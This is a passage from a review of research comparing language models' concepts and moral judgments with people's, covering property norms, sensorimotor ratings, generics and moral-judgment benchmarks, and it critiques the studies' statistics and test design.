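This was a strong result for an early model, although GPT-3 had advantages. Every prompt included answers from the McRae norms, and Hansen and Hebart acknowledge that GPT-3 may have been imitating those answers. Both human sets had also been public for years. The 317 concepts include animals, fruit, clothing and vehicles, so easy contrasts between categories probably account for a good part of the correlation. Among 45 land animals, GPT-3's lists grouped the farm animals together, while the CSLB lists grouped the dangerous ones more closely.

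A model can also get a good similarity score while assigning false properties to concepts. If it listed teeth as a property of every bird, birds would still come out as similar to one another. Mukherjee and colleagues report that a version of GPT-3 answered that alligators are not green and that they can suck up dust from surfaces.

### Unsaid knowledge, or a habit of saying yes

In their 2023 study of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, Suresh and colleagues used GPT-3 both to list each concept's properties and to verify which properties applied to which concepts. The lists contained 580 different properties, so the table of concepts and properties had 30 × 580 = 17,400 cells. Before verification, 786 cells (4.5%) held a 1, meaning that GPT-3 had listed that property for that concept. The researchers then asked GPT-3 about every pair of concept and property, in questions such as "Are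 alligators ectothermic?", and the number of ones rose to 7,845 (45%).

Some of this increase must come from true properties that the lists left out, such as the cello's long neck, but 45% looks high. If every property were true of everything in one group and nothing in the other, exactly half the cells would contain a 1. Many properties are narrower. For example, only some reptiles have shells, and only some tools have blades. Unless GPT-3 listed mostly broad properties, such as "is useful", it probably answered yes too often. Anyone with the Leuven norms could check this by counting the 1s in the human table for the same 30 concepts.

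GPT-3's verified table matched the human similarity structure well, but this doesn't rule out a bias toward answering yes. A model that accepted too many properties for every concept would still separate tools from reptiles.

Mukherjee and colleagues found more direct evidence of the habit of saying yes in FLAN-T5 XXL, an open Google model, which produced many false positives when they tested it against the Leuven norms. However, they counted a property as true only if all four raters had accepted it, so they scored the model's yes as an error even when three of the four raters agreed with it. Suresh and colleagues used the same norms in 2023 and counted a property as true if even one rater had accepted it. The same model could look much more prone to saying yes under the first rule than under the second, so it would be best to report results under both.

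Most pairs in a large table are false, so percentage agreement would flatter a model that always says no. Both studies by Suresh's group that scored verification against people therefore used a measure from signal detection:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of true properties the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false properties it accepts. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that accepts true and false properties equally often scores 0.

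### The AI-assisted norms for 786 concepts

In 2025, Suresh and colleagues used models to do the verification for a much larger set, called NOVA. Fifty people listed properties for 786 everyday concepts. Another 556 people checked about 10,500 randomly chosen concept-property pairs and disagreed on about 40%. The researchers scored several models on the 6,122 pairs where everyone agreed. FLAN-T5 did best among the open models, although it accepted too many pairs, so they had it check all 6.4 million remaining pairs and had GPT-4o recheck every pair it accepted.

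The average number of properties per concept rose from about 20 to about 700. The researchers acknowledge that some of the properties may be false, but they cite a d′ above 3 and suggest that people know considerably more about everyday things than earlier norms recorded.

A d′ of 3 can't show how many of the 700 are false. Consider two invented models that both reach it, each accepting 700 of about 8,200 properties for a typical concept:

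| | Cautious model | Yes-prone model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts true properties | 75% | 93.3% |
| Accepts false properties | 1% | 6.7% |
| d′ | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| False properties among the 700 | about 74 | about 536 |

The models are equally good at telling true from false, but about a tenth of one model's list is wrong, compared with about three quarters of the other's. False properties greatly outnumber true ones, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many errors. Having GPT-4o recheck each of FLAN-T5's yes answers should have moved NOVA toward the cautious column, but the published counts make it hard to tell how far. FLAN-T5's 534,010 acceptances come to 679 per concept, and the 20 or so properties that people listed bring the total to about 700. Either GPT-4o rejected almost nothing, or 534,010 is the number left after its check.

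The instructions also differed. The human raters were told to count a property as true if it is sometimes true, such as "brown" for a dog, but the models' prompt did not include this rule.

To test whether the added properties were useful, the researchers gave 31 students 1,424 triplets on which the human-only table and NOVA disagreed. For example, NOVA put an accordion closer to a flute than to a geyser, and the human-only table did the reverse. The students' majority choice matched NOVA on 86.2% of the triplets. Because the test included only disagreements, this figure doesn't measure NOVA's accuracy on ordinary triplets. In the human-only table, 78% of properties belonged to just one concept, so many pairs shared few or no properties and their similarity ranking was close to arbitrary. The result is good evidence that unverified lists measure similarity badly, but weaker evidence that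 the added properties are true, because a table with many errors can still rank similarity correctly.

### Rating properties instead of listing them

Researchers can also ask how strongly a property applies, for example how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Qihui Xu and colleagues, whose study of about 4,442 words came up earlier, collected such ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, using 18 scales from two large sets of human norms. For each scale, they tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

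| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor, such as emotional tone or size | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory, such as smell or touch | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor, such as use of the hands or torso | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

When the researchers compared similarity structures instead, the OpenAI models again did worst on motor features, but the Google models did about equally badly on sensory and motor ones.

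GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on features related to vision, which Xu and colleagues connect with its training on images. But the two models differ in many other ways, and there is later evidence against this explanation. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with versions that also handle images, and the text-only models gave more human-like ratings at both sizes.

The sensory gap has also shrunk since then. Chlapanis and colleagues had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. These are the correlations with people for three of the strongest:

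| Model | Five sensory scales | Emotion, morality and similar | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The claim that language models can't rate sensory features as people do no longer seems right, although the words and scales differ from those in the earlier study. Movement is still a weak point, and larger models don't reliably do better on it.

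Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how they experience words through the senses and movement. The correlation between the model's similarity structure and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, so the model had done more than memorize English ratings. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match on motor features also improved.

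Wu and colleagues describe this as reorganizing the model's representations to be more "embodied". A simpler explanation is that the model already had much of the relevant knowledge and learned how people use the scale. Before training, its ratings of visual experience correlated slightly negatively with people's, which is odd for a model that can describe what things look like. Fine-tuning on questions and answers about similar material also barely improved the ratings. Neither kind of training gave the model any experience of smelling or grasping things, but whether a word needs such experience to refer to something is a separate question.

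### What models list when nobody suggests a property

In rating and verification tasks, models judge properties supplied to them. Chlapanis and colleagues also had the 21 models list properties of abstract nouns themselves. The best scores on these listing tests were only 0.38 and 0.37, against human ceilings above 0.9.

The score compares the kinds of properties that models and people list, not the properties themselves. In the first experiment, a language model sorted every answer into one of four kinds: sensorimotor, internal state or emotion, social, and verbal association. For each word, the researchers calculated the share of its properties in each kind, then correlated the models' shares with people's across words. If people answered "anger" for "justice" and a model answered "relief", both would count as emotion. A model could therefore get a perfect score without naming any property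 that people named, which makes the low scores more striking.

About a third of people's answers described emotions or other internal states, compared with 8% to 14% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly half of these models' answers were verbal associations, compared with about a quarter of people's. The models also gave answers much more similar to one another's than to people's.

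The researchers tried several ways to close the gap. Asking for 12 properties instead of four left every score below 0.36. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 but didn't help GPT-5.4. Two small base models scored 0.41 and 0.45, higher than their instruction-tuned versions, so part of the gap may come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. However, the base models needed extra examples to do the task at all, and those examples influenced which properties they listed.

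The paper's figures don't really support its description of the gap as specific to abstract concepts. On 119 concrete words, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, better than on abstract words but still far below the human ceiling of 0.92.

The difference between listing and rating remains when both tasks use the same words. On 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, with three kinds of property, the models averaged 0.58 for rating and 0.31 for listing. Dividing these by the human reliabilities, as the paper does, gives 78% and 32%. Dividing by the square roots of the reliabilities, as in the noise ceiling defined earlier, gives about 67% and 31%, so the conclusion is the same.

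A poor listing score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, and a good rating score is weak evidence that it will use the knowledge unprompted. The choice of test should depend on what the model will do. Verification or rating better matches the task of judging whether particular cases fit a description, while listing better matches drafting a policy on "health" from scratch, because nobody may think to ask about a property that the model leaves out.

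Verification can also reveal differences in extension that property lists miss. Ana and Ben would list much the same properties for "fish", such as fins and scales. Neither would think of "suckles its young", but the table would include that property if someone had listed it for "cow". Ben counts whales as fish, so he should accept the property for "fish" under the rule that sometimes true counts as true. Ana should reject it.

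### Common properties and characteristic ones

A table of ones and zeros gives every true property the same value, although people distinguish among them. People accept "Ducks lay eggs", although only adult females do. They also accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Sentences like these, about a kind in general, are called *generics*. One explanation is that people accept generics about properties that seem characteristic of a kind and reject those about properties that are merely common among its members.

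The October 2026 paper *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* tested whether 12 models make this distinction. The hardest comparison was between 12 sentences like "Ducks lay eggs" and 12 like "Cars have radios". People judge the properties in the first group to be slightly less common, so a model that relied only on frequency should rate them as less characteristic. Seven of the 12 models rated them as more characteristic, even after the researchers controlled for each model's estimates of how common the properties were. The two reasoning models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, made the distinction clearly, with gaps of more than three points on a scale from −3 to +3. Llama 3.1 70B tended to rate the second group as more characteristic. With only 12 sentences per group, the test could miss a real difference in any one model.

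The question explained the distinction before asking for a rating, so this was another test of recognition. The paper also found that the distinction generally affects which generics the models accept. For instance, most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", even though they rated the property as common. But whether a model accepted a sentence depended most on whether it rated the sentence as factually accurate. There are no human ratings of factual accuracy for these sentences, so it's unclear whether models and people differ in this respect.

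A model that matched people on all of this would understand something about ducks that isn't captured in a table of ones and zeros. It still wouldn't have a rule for what counts as a duck, because properties associated with ducks, such as laying eggs, don't apply to every duck. Drakes, for example, don't lay eggs.

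## Comparing moral judgments

Tests of moral concepts use people's own judgments as the standard because no expert can settle a question like whether it is wrong to read a neighbor's medical file out of curiosity, as a zoologist could settle whether male ducks lay eggs. When a model disagrees with those judgments, either the model or the people may be mistaken, or the question may have more than one reasonable answer.

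Most studies treat the reference answers as correct and count any disagreement as the model's error. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' labels. Only ten assessed whether reasonable people could accept a verdict.

### What a moral label records

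ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, has five parts. The commonsense questions are about whether an act is morally wrong, and they are the only ones that test the concept "wrong" directly. The deontology questions, named after the ethics of duty, are about whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable, and the justice questions are about whether an expectation is reasonable. The utilitarian questions are about which of two situations is better, and the virtue questions are about whether someone shows a given character trait.

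Among other collections, Social Chemistry 101 and the Commonsense Norm Bank cover everyday norms and conduct, and MoralChoice consists of dilemmas. Psychologists have also written many vignettes, which are short descriptions of acts for people to rate.

| Dataset | What the label records |
|---|---|
| ETHICS | One answer to the question for that part |
| Social Chemistry 101 | The moral attributes people assign to a social norm |
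| Commonsense Norm Bank | Crowd workers' verdicts, used to train a model called Delphi to predict such verdicts |
| MoralChoice | Which of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill" |
| Rated vignettes | People's average rating, from very immoral to very moral |

The labels in the ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas don't identify the right action, so a model that always follows the rule can be described as strict but not as 100% accurate.

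Nearly all of these datasets also isolate the morally important event for the model. A vignette about a nurse and a medical file leaves out the rest of the nurse's shift, so the model doesn't have to notice that something morally important has happened. Snoswell and colleagues found only one study in which models had to find what mattered in an unfiltered stream of information.

Cultures disagree about morality too, so a single set of labels can't represent them all. Almost all the theories behind the 69 evaluations came from Western philosophy and psychology. If a model's verdicts differ from those of American raters, one overall score can't show whether the model has a different concept of "wrong" or has the same concept but the moral views of another community.

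### Majority, spread and reasons

Suppose 100 people read about the nurse. Seventy say that what she did was wrong, mostly because she invaded her neighbor's privacy, and 30 say it wasn't. A model answers "wrong" every time, on the grounds that she broke a hospital rule.

The model's verdicts always match the majority label, but they match the spread of human verdicts less well, since 100% of the model's verdicts are "wrong" compared with 70% of people's. The model's reason also differs from people's, which could lead to different verdicts in other cases. For example, if the hospital had no rule against looking at files, people would probably give the same verdict, but the model might not.

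Most published scores measure only agreement with a majority or an average.

### A correlation of 0.95

The best-known result comes from Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They took vignettes from five psychology papers, about acts ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. They showed GPT-3.5 sixteen of these with their human ratings, then asked it to rate another 464. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95. In the one dataset where they could compare subgroups, the correlation was above 0.93 for every gender and age group.

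The researchers checked that GPT-3.5 hadn't simply memorized the vignettes, but they still called the finding "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgments may be easier to predict than they seem because many depend on a few obvious features, such as whether someone intentionally harmed a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 matched people's judgments less closely when intuitions conflicted. Unlike people, it didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

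Mixing good and bad acts makes a high correlation easier to reach. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, repeated the test with 30 of the vignettes, four models and new human raters. On a scale from −4 to +4, people's average ratings fell between −3.5 and −1.9 for the 14 bad acts and between 2.4 and 3.4 for the 16 good acts. A rater who gave every bad act one number and every good act another would correlate with these averages at 0.99. The models' correlations were 0.97 to 0.99, which shows only that they could tell good acts from bad ones. The full set of 464 vignettes probably varies more in severity, but the contrast between good and bad acts must still account for a good part of the 0.95 correlation.

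Correlation also does not measure systematic exaggeration. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts more favorably than people did, and bad acts more harshly. One model used only 9 different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Averaging partly explains this difference, because an average over many people can take almost any value, while a single answer is usually a round number.

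Schröder and colleagues then changed a few words in each vignette so that it described a very different act.

| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

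On average, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25. The models' correlations with people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Noise in the human averages can't explain the drop, since nearly 190 people rated each version. The instructions also told people and models that any strange wording was not a mistake.

These models seem to have judged some acts by how the sentence sounded, applying the concept "sounds cruel" instead of "wrong". Only the reworded vignettes reveal the difference. The four models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. All are old, and a current model would very likely notice the shave. The rewordings are still an easy check for any model whose judgments correlate highly with people's.

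### Same verdict, different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared both verdicts and reasons. They selected 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each part, excluding items that a reader could answer from surface wording or general knowledge. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, and seven models filled in the same form. The table shows how often the three leading models matched the human majority.

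| Part | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ChatGPT 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 91.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Deontology | 93.9% | 88.8% | 87.8% |
| Justice | 82.0% | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| Utilitarianism | 91.9% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| Virtue | 86.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| All items | 88.9% | 88.7% | 88.3% |

The four open models, from the Gemma family and a Slovene offshoot of it, scored 78.5% to 85.9% overall, but with some odd failures on particular types of items. Gemma 12B, for example, matched people on 91% of the commonsense items but only 50.5% of the utilitarian ones, which is about chance.

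Pairs of annotators agreed 88.1% of the time. With three annotators and two possible answers, they were therefore unanimous on about 82% of items and split two to one on the rest. A leading model would then agree with a single annotator on roughly 84% to 89% of items, depending on how often it sided with the majority in the split cases. These models thus agreed with the annotators' verdicts about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

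The kappas in the paper make the models look better than that. They are 0.849 to 0.857 for the leading models against the human majority, and only 0.755 among the annotators. Rearranging the kappa formula gives the chance agreement behind each figure:

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ).

Chance agreement is (0.889 − 0.857)/(1 − 0.857), or about 0.22, for the best model and (0.881 − 0.755)/(1 − 0.755), or about 0.51, for the annotators, so the two kappas aren't comparable. The 0.51 is plausible because chance agreement is at least about one half when two judges choose between two answers in similar proportions. The 0.22 probably comes from pooling the answers to all five parts into one longer list of categories. If chance agreement were 0.51 for the models too, their kappas would be 0.76 to 0.77, close to the annotators' 0.755.

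For the commonsense items, each person or model that judged an act wrong also marked one or more of ten principles that the act violated, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both judges marked by the number that either marked. If a person marks harm and honesty and a model marks harm and respect, they share one of three principles, so the overlap is 0.33.

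| Reasons | Between people | Between leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense principles (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Deontology principles (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails (same choice) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Justice reason (same choice) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

On commonsense principles, the overlap between models and people is 0.350, which is 83% of the 0.420 overlap between two people. In the other rows, the figure is 85% to 89%. An overlap of 0.350 is therefore weak evidence that models and people are not aligned, because people don't overlap much more with each other. The comparison between people and models also appears to include the weaker open models, so the leading ones may do better. The overlap also falls if one judge marks more principles than the other, even when both have the same main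 reason.

The figure of 0.687 shows that the leading models resemble one another, but it doesn't measure how far their moral judgments are from people's.

The paper's title has better support in the kinds of reasons models favored, which differed from people's too consistently to be random disagreement. When judging excuses, people most often marked the excuse as irrelevant (37.9%), while the leading models marked "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. In one item, a driver says he needn't pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong. In the deontology items, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, whereas the models rarely cited it.

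Some of these differences may come from how the models read the form. In another item, someone refuses to walk the dog because he walked it yesterday. The annotators again chose "irrelevant", while several models chose "morally wrong", which is an oddly strong label for such a minor failing. Those models still rejected the excuse, even though the story involved no crime, and they may have used "morally wrong" to mean little more than "no good". Machidon and colleagues also caution that the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

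Models that agreed with people's verdicts did not reliably share their reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons differed from people's considerably more than Claude's did.

### Dilemmas that divide people

A majority label is least informative on questions that divide people, and people often want advice on those questions. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied such cases using a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They collected 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts. If 60% of the human verdicts and 90% of the model's were "acceptable", the gap was 0.30.

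The GPT models had an average gap of about 0.25, and the Claude models about 0.28. Combining the answers of all ten models reduced the gap to 0.22. Telling a GPT model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender didn't reduce the gap.

Two simple strategies, always giving the majority verdict and tossing a coin, help put these numbers in context. The researchers divided the dilemmas into five nearly equal groups by the size of the human majority, and the table uses the midpoint of each group.

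| Size of human majority | Gap if always giving the majority verdict | Gap if tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who knew the majority verdict in every case and someone who knew nothing would both get an average gap of 0.25, the same as the GPT models. The average is therefore nearly useless without the breakdown.

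The breakdown looks more like the first strategy. The models' judgments were close to people's when at least 90% of commenters agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the mixture of models and 0.34 for the GPT models, which often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". The researchers correctly read this as a failure to represent human disagreement, but any decisive adviser would show the same pattern, including a person who had thought carefully about the dilemma. A more direct test would be to ask the model what share of people would find the behavior acceptable.

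The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy, the models' most common value, accounted for 22.3% of their mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Russo and colleagues reduced the gap between model and human judgments by giving the model a few values with each question, drawn at random in proportion to how often people cite them on that topic. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08. On the most divided dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. Random answers could also produce the drop on those dilemmas, but not the drop in the average. Because the values came from the commenters' own explanations, the result shows that a prompt can make a model reproduce human disagreement, not that the model had already learned it.

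The commenters also judged the original posts, while the models judged rewritten ones. To keep the models from recognizing the forum, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post, then kept only the 7.2% of posts that it no longer linked to Reddit. Losing a detail in rewriting could change a verdict, so some of the gap between human and model verdicts may come from the rewriting rather than from different moral judgments.

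Forcing a choice between two verdicts may hide other kinds of agreement. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added two options to each dilemma, a compromise and a way of reframing the problem. On the paper's "Advisor" dilemmas, GPT-5 chose an added option 79.5% of the time when people did, and an original option 50.0% of the time when people did, which suggests partial agreement. On the "Agent" dilemmas, the figures were 66.0% and 35.3%. GPT-5 chose the added options more often on these dilemmas, but this hardly depended on what people chose: it picked an original option about 35% of the time when people did and 34% of the time when they didn't.

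### When the details change

A person who wouldn't smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for a daughter. A model with the same moral concepts as people should respond similarly to such details. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested this by adding details to ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas. In one, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The new versions stated the good consequences of breaking a moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family members.

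Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. To see whether people respond to the same dilemmas, Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of them, showing each person one version of each. They first sorted the original dilemmas by whether most answers favored breaking the rule, most favored keeping it, or neither did, and counted how often a model and people fell in the same group. They then correlated the model's shifts with people's across the 20 dilemmas. These are the results for five models:

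| Model | Agreement on original dilemmas | Consequences | Suffering | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | −0.31 | −0.04 | 0.25 |

Models that agree with people on the original dilemmas are somewhat more likely to respond to changes in detail as people do, but there are many exceptions. Across all 22 models, agreement on the original dilemmas correlated at 0.34 to 0.47 with how well a model's shifts in judgment matched people's. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only 7 of the 20 original dilemmas, but its judgments shifted more like theirs than GPT-5.1's did. Sauter and Schirmer conclude from cases like this that the two kinds of agreement are "largely detached", though their full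 results suggest a milder conclusion.

Even this estimate is uncertain, because the survey was small. If the 132 participants were spread evenly over the four versions, about 33 people judged each one. The sampling error in each dilemma's measured human shift would then have a standard deviation of about 0.11. The reported effect sizes imply that the measured shifts had a standard deviation across dilemmas of 0.11 to 0.16. Chance could therefore account for between nearly half and almost all of their variance. Even a model that shifted exactly as people do might score only about 0.7 for suffering or family, and perhaps much less for consequences. Ten times as many participants would cut the sampling error by about two thirds.

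The average shifts are more reliable. People became more willing to break the rule in all three conditions, by 12 points for family, 10 for suffering and 8 for consequences. In most models, consequences produced the largest shift. The order for people is uncertain because the three estimates have overlapping margins of error, but the models seem to give family ties less weight than people do.

### Training for approved answers

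Developers train chatbots to give answers, including moral ones, that human raters approve of or that follow written principles. They don't train them to judge lions and banjos as people do. This training creates another rival concept, because a model might use "wrong" for whatever its developer's raters would disapprove of. That would match ordinary usage on theft, cruelty and most other familiar cases.

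Such training should make a model agree more with the majority wherever the approved answer is also the popular one, but match the spread of human answers less, because the model will keep giving the approved answer. An early example is in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, which tried to replicate 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5. Six were impossible to analyze because the model gave the same "correct answer" almost every time, including to questions about moral philosophy.

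Training could also make a model disagree with people when the cautious answer is unpopular. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, people chose to break the rule 57% of the time. On a larger set of 108 dilemmas, Anthropic's models did so 34% of the time and OpenAI's 29%. People's choices also changed considerably when a dilemma involved an explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians were in danger, but the models' choices barely changed. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training to follow instructions is the cause. This is plausible, but the models also differ from one another in size and training data.

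Three of their models come closer to a controlled comparison because they share a base model, Mistral 7B. The three agreed with people to a similar degree on the original dilemmas, at 0.35 to 0.40, but the correlations between how their judgments and people's shifted in response to suffering were −0.01, 0.22 and 0.61. Later training may change how a model responds to details without changing its score on ordinary cases. However, some of that difference is surely due to chance, since there were only 20 dilemmas and the human data were so noisy.

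A better experiment would test an open model before and after approval training, on moral items and on a control task such as typicality ratings. The control is necessary because training also makes a model better at answering questions of any kind. If agreement with human judgments rose much more on the moral items than on the control task, the training probably taught the model which moral answers to give.

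### Is agreement evidence of moral understanding?

The models' performance would be hard to explain if they had no grasp of moral concepts. Memorization can't fully explain it, because the Reddit dilemmas in the study by Russo and colleagues date from after the GPT models' training cutoff, and the models still matched people's judgments when people agreed with each other. The models in the ETHICS study answered five different kinds of question about as well as another annotator would. If verdicts depend mainly on features such as intention, harm and a vulnerable victim, a model that picks up on those features is doing part of what people do when they judge an act.

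The lack of an independent standard strengthens this argument in one way. People as a group can be wrong about whether whales are fish, so a model could match them perfectly and still misclassify whales. Some philosophers think that moral truth, unlike zoological truth, depends on human judgment. If they are right, matching people's considered judgments is closer to getting the answer right in ethics than in zoology, although a ten-minute survey may not capture considered judgments.

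Scientific American reported that 900 evaluators rated GPT-4o's moral advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's. But the ratings may partly reflect how well the advice was written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to a similar study of GPT-4, makes that objection in its title.

The evidence for understanding is also uneven. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with four models of the time and found that the match with people varied from one experiment to another. A high score on one set of vignettes is therefore weak evidence of how closely a model will match people on another, and it doesn't show that the model will act on its judgments.

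*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing for language models, uses the term "construct equivalence" for the underlying problem of whether a test measures the same trait or value in a model as in people. The alternatives considered so far are that a model might use "wrong" to mean "sounds cruel", "breaks a rule" or "would displease the raters". The case of the shaved elder tests the first, and a nurse who breaks a hospital rule to save a patient tests the second. The third is the hardest to test because it requires a case where the developer's raters and the wider public disagree, and developers rarely publish what their raters said.

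## Testing unusual cases that separate similar concepts

Researchers can learn more about a model's concept of "wrong" from one question about a nurse who breaks a hospital rule to save a patient than from many questions about theft and cruelty. They can look for such cases systematically.

### Designing the test

The researcher starts by writing down rival concepts. For "fish", one rival is Ben's concept, which covers anything with fins that swims by bending its body. Another covers any animal that has a backbone and lives in water. Both match Ana's answers for the cod, the eel, the squid and the lemon. The researcher then looks for items on which the concepts differ.

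| Item | Ana's concept | Fins, and swims by bending its body | Backbone, and lives in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cod | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crab | No | No | No |
| Whale | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seahorse | Yes | No | Yes |

The whale and the seahorse are enough to tell all three concepts apart. A real test needs several items of each kind, because the model may have wrong information about seahorses. The cod and the crab remain as controls, since a model that gets them wrong has probably misinterpreted the question.

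People should judge the items before anyone sees the model's answers. Otherwise, researchers may be tempted to drop an awkward item after the model has "failed" it.

To test whether a language model can tell fish from mammals, researchers can describe an unnamed animal that has fins, swims by bending its body, breathes air and suckles its young, then ask whether it is a fish. This is a better test than asking whether a whale is a fish, because the model's training text contains that answer many times. The model could get whales right and still classify animals that nobody has written about by their shape. If it says that whales aren't fish but the described animal is, it was probably just recalling the answer about whales.

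Researchers can find rival concepts in a model's earlier mistakes, in its property lists, or in what the system can observe. A hospital's system gets medical records, so "has no diagnosis on record" is an obvious rival for "healthy". A patient with undiagnosed diabetes would separate these concepts, as would a healthy person whose record contains a cancer diagnosis by mistake.

The same approach works for inferences. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 792 pairs of arguments. In one kind of argument, people hear that crows and peacocks share an unfamiliar property and judge whether all birds have it. Hearing that rabbits have it too can make people less confident, because the property no longer seems special to birds. GPT-4 matched people on most of the patterns tested, but not on this one.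 A model that treated every extra example as more support would pass many of the other items but fail the ones that test this pattern.

Testing unusual cases can rule out only the rival concepts that researchers have thought of. A random sample of items is still useful because it may reveal unexpected disagreements.

### Lookalikes, altered animals and invented metals

A concept is too narrow if it excludes atypical members, such as seahorses from fish, and too broad if it includes non-members that look typical, such as whales as fish or wax apples as fruit. But an animal's looks, behavior and ancestry usually go together, so few real animals can show which of these a concept depends on.

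Transformation studies alter a thing's features to test whether people think its category has changed too. JoVE, a journal that demonstrates experimental methods on video, describes how the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that was given a white stripe and implanted glands to make it look and smell like a skunk, then asked them which animal it was. In a story about an artifact, doctors saw the handle and spout off a coffeepot, cut a window in it and fill it with bird food. The contrast is useful because many people would accept that the coffeepot has become a bird feeder but not that the raccoon has become a skunk.

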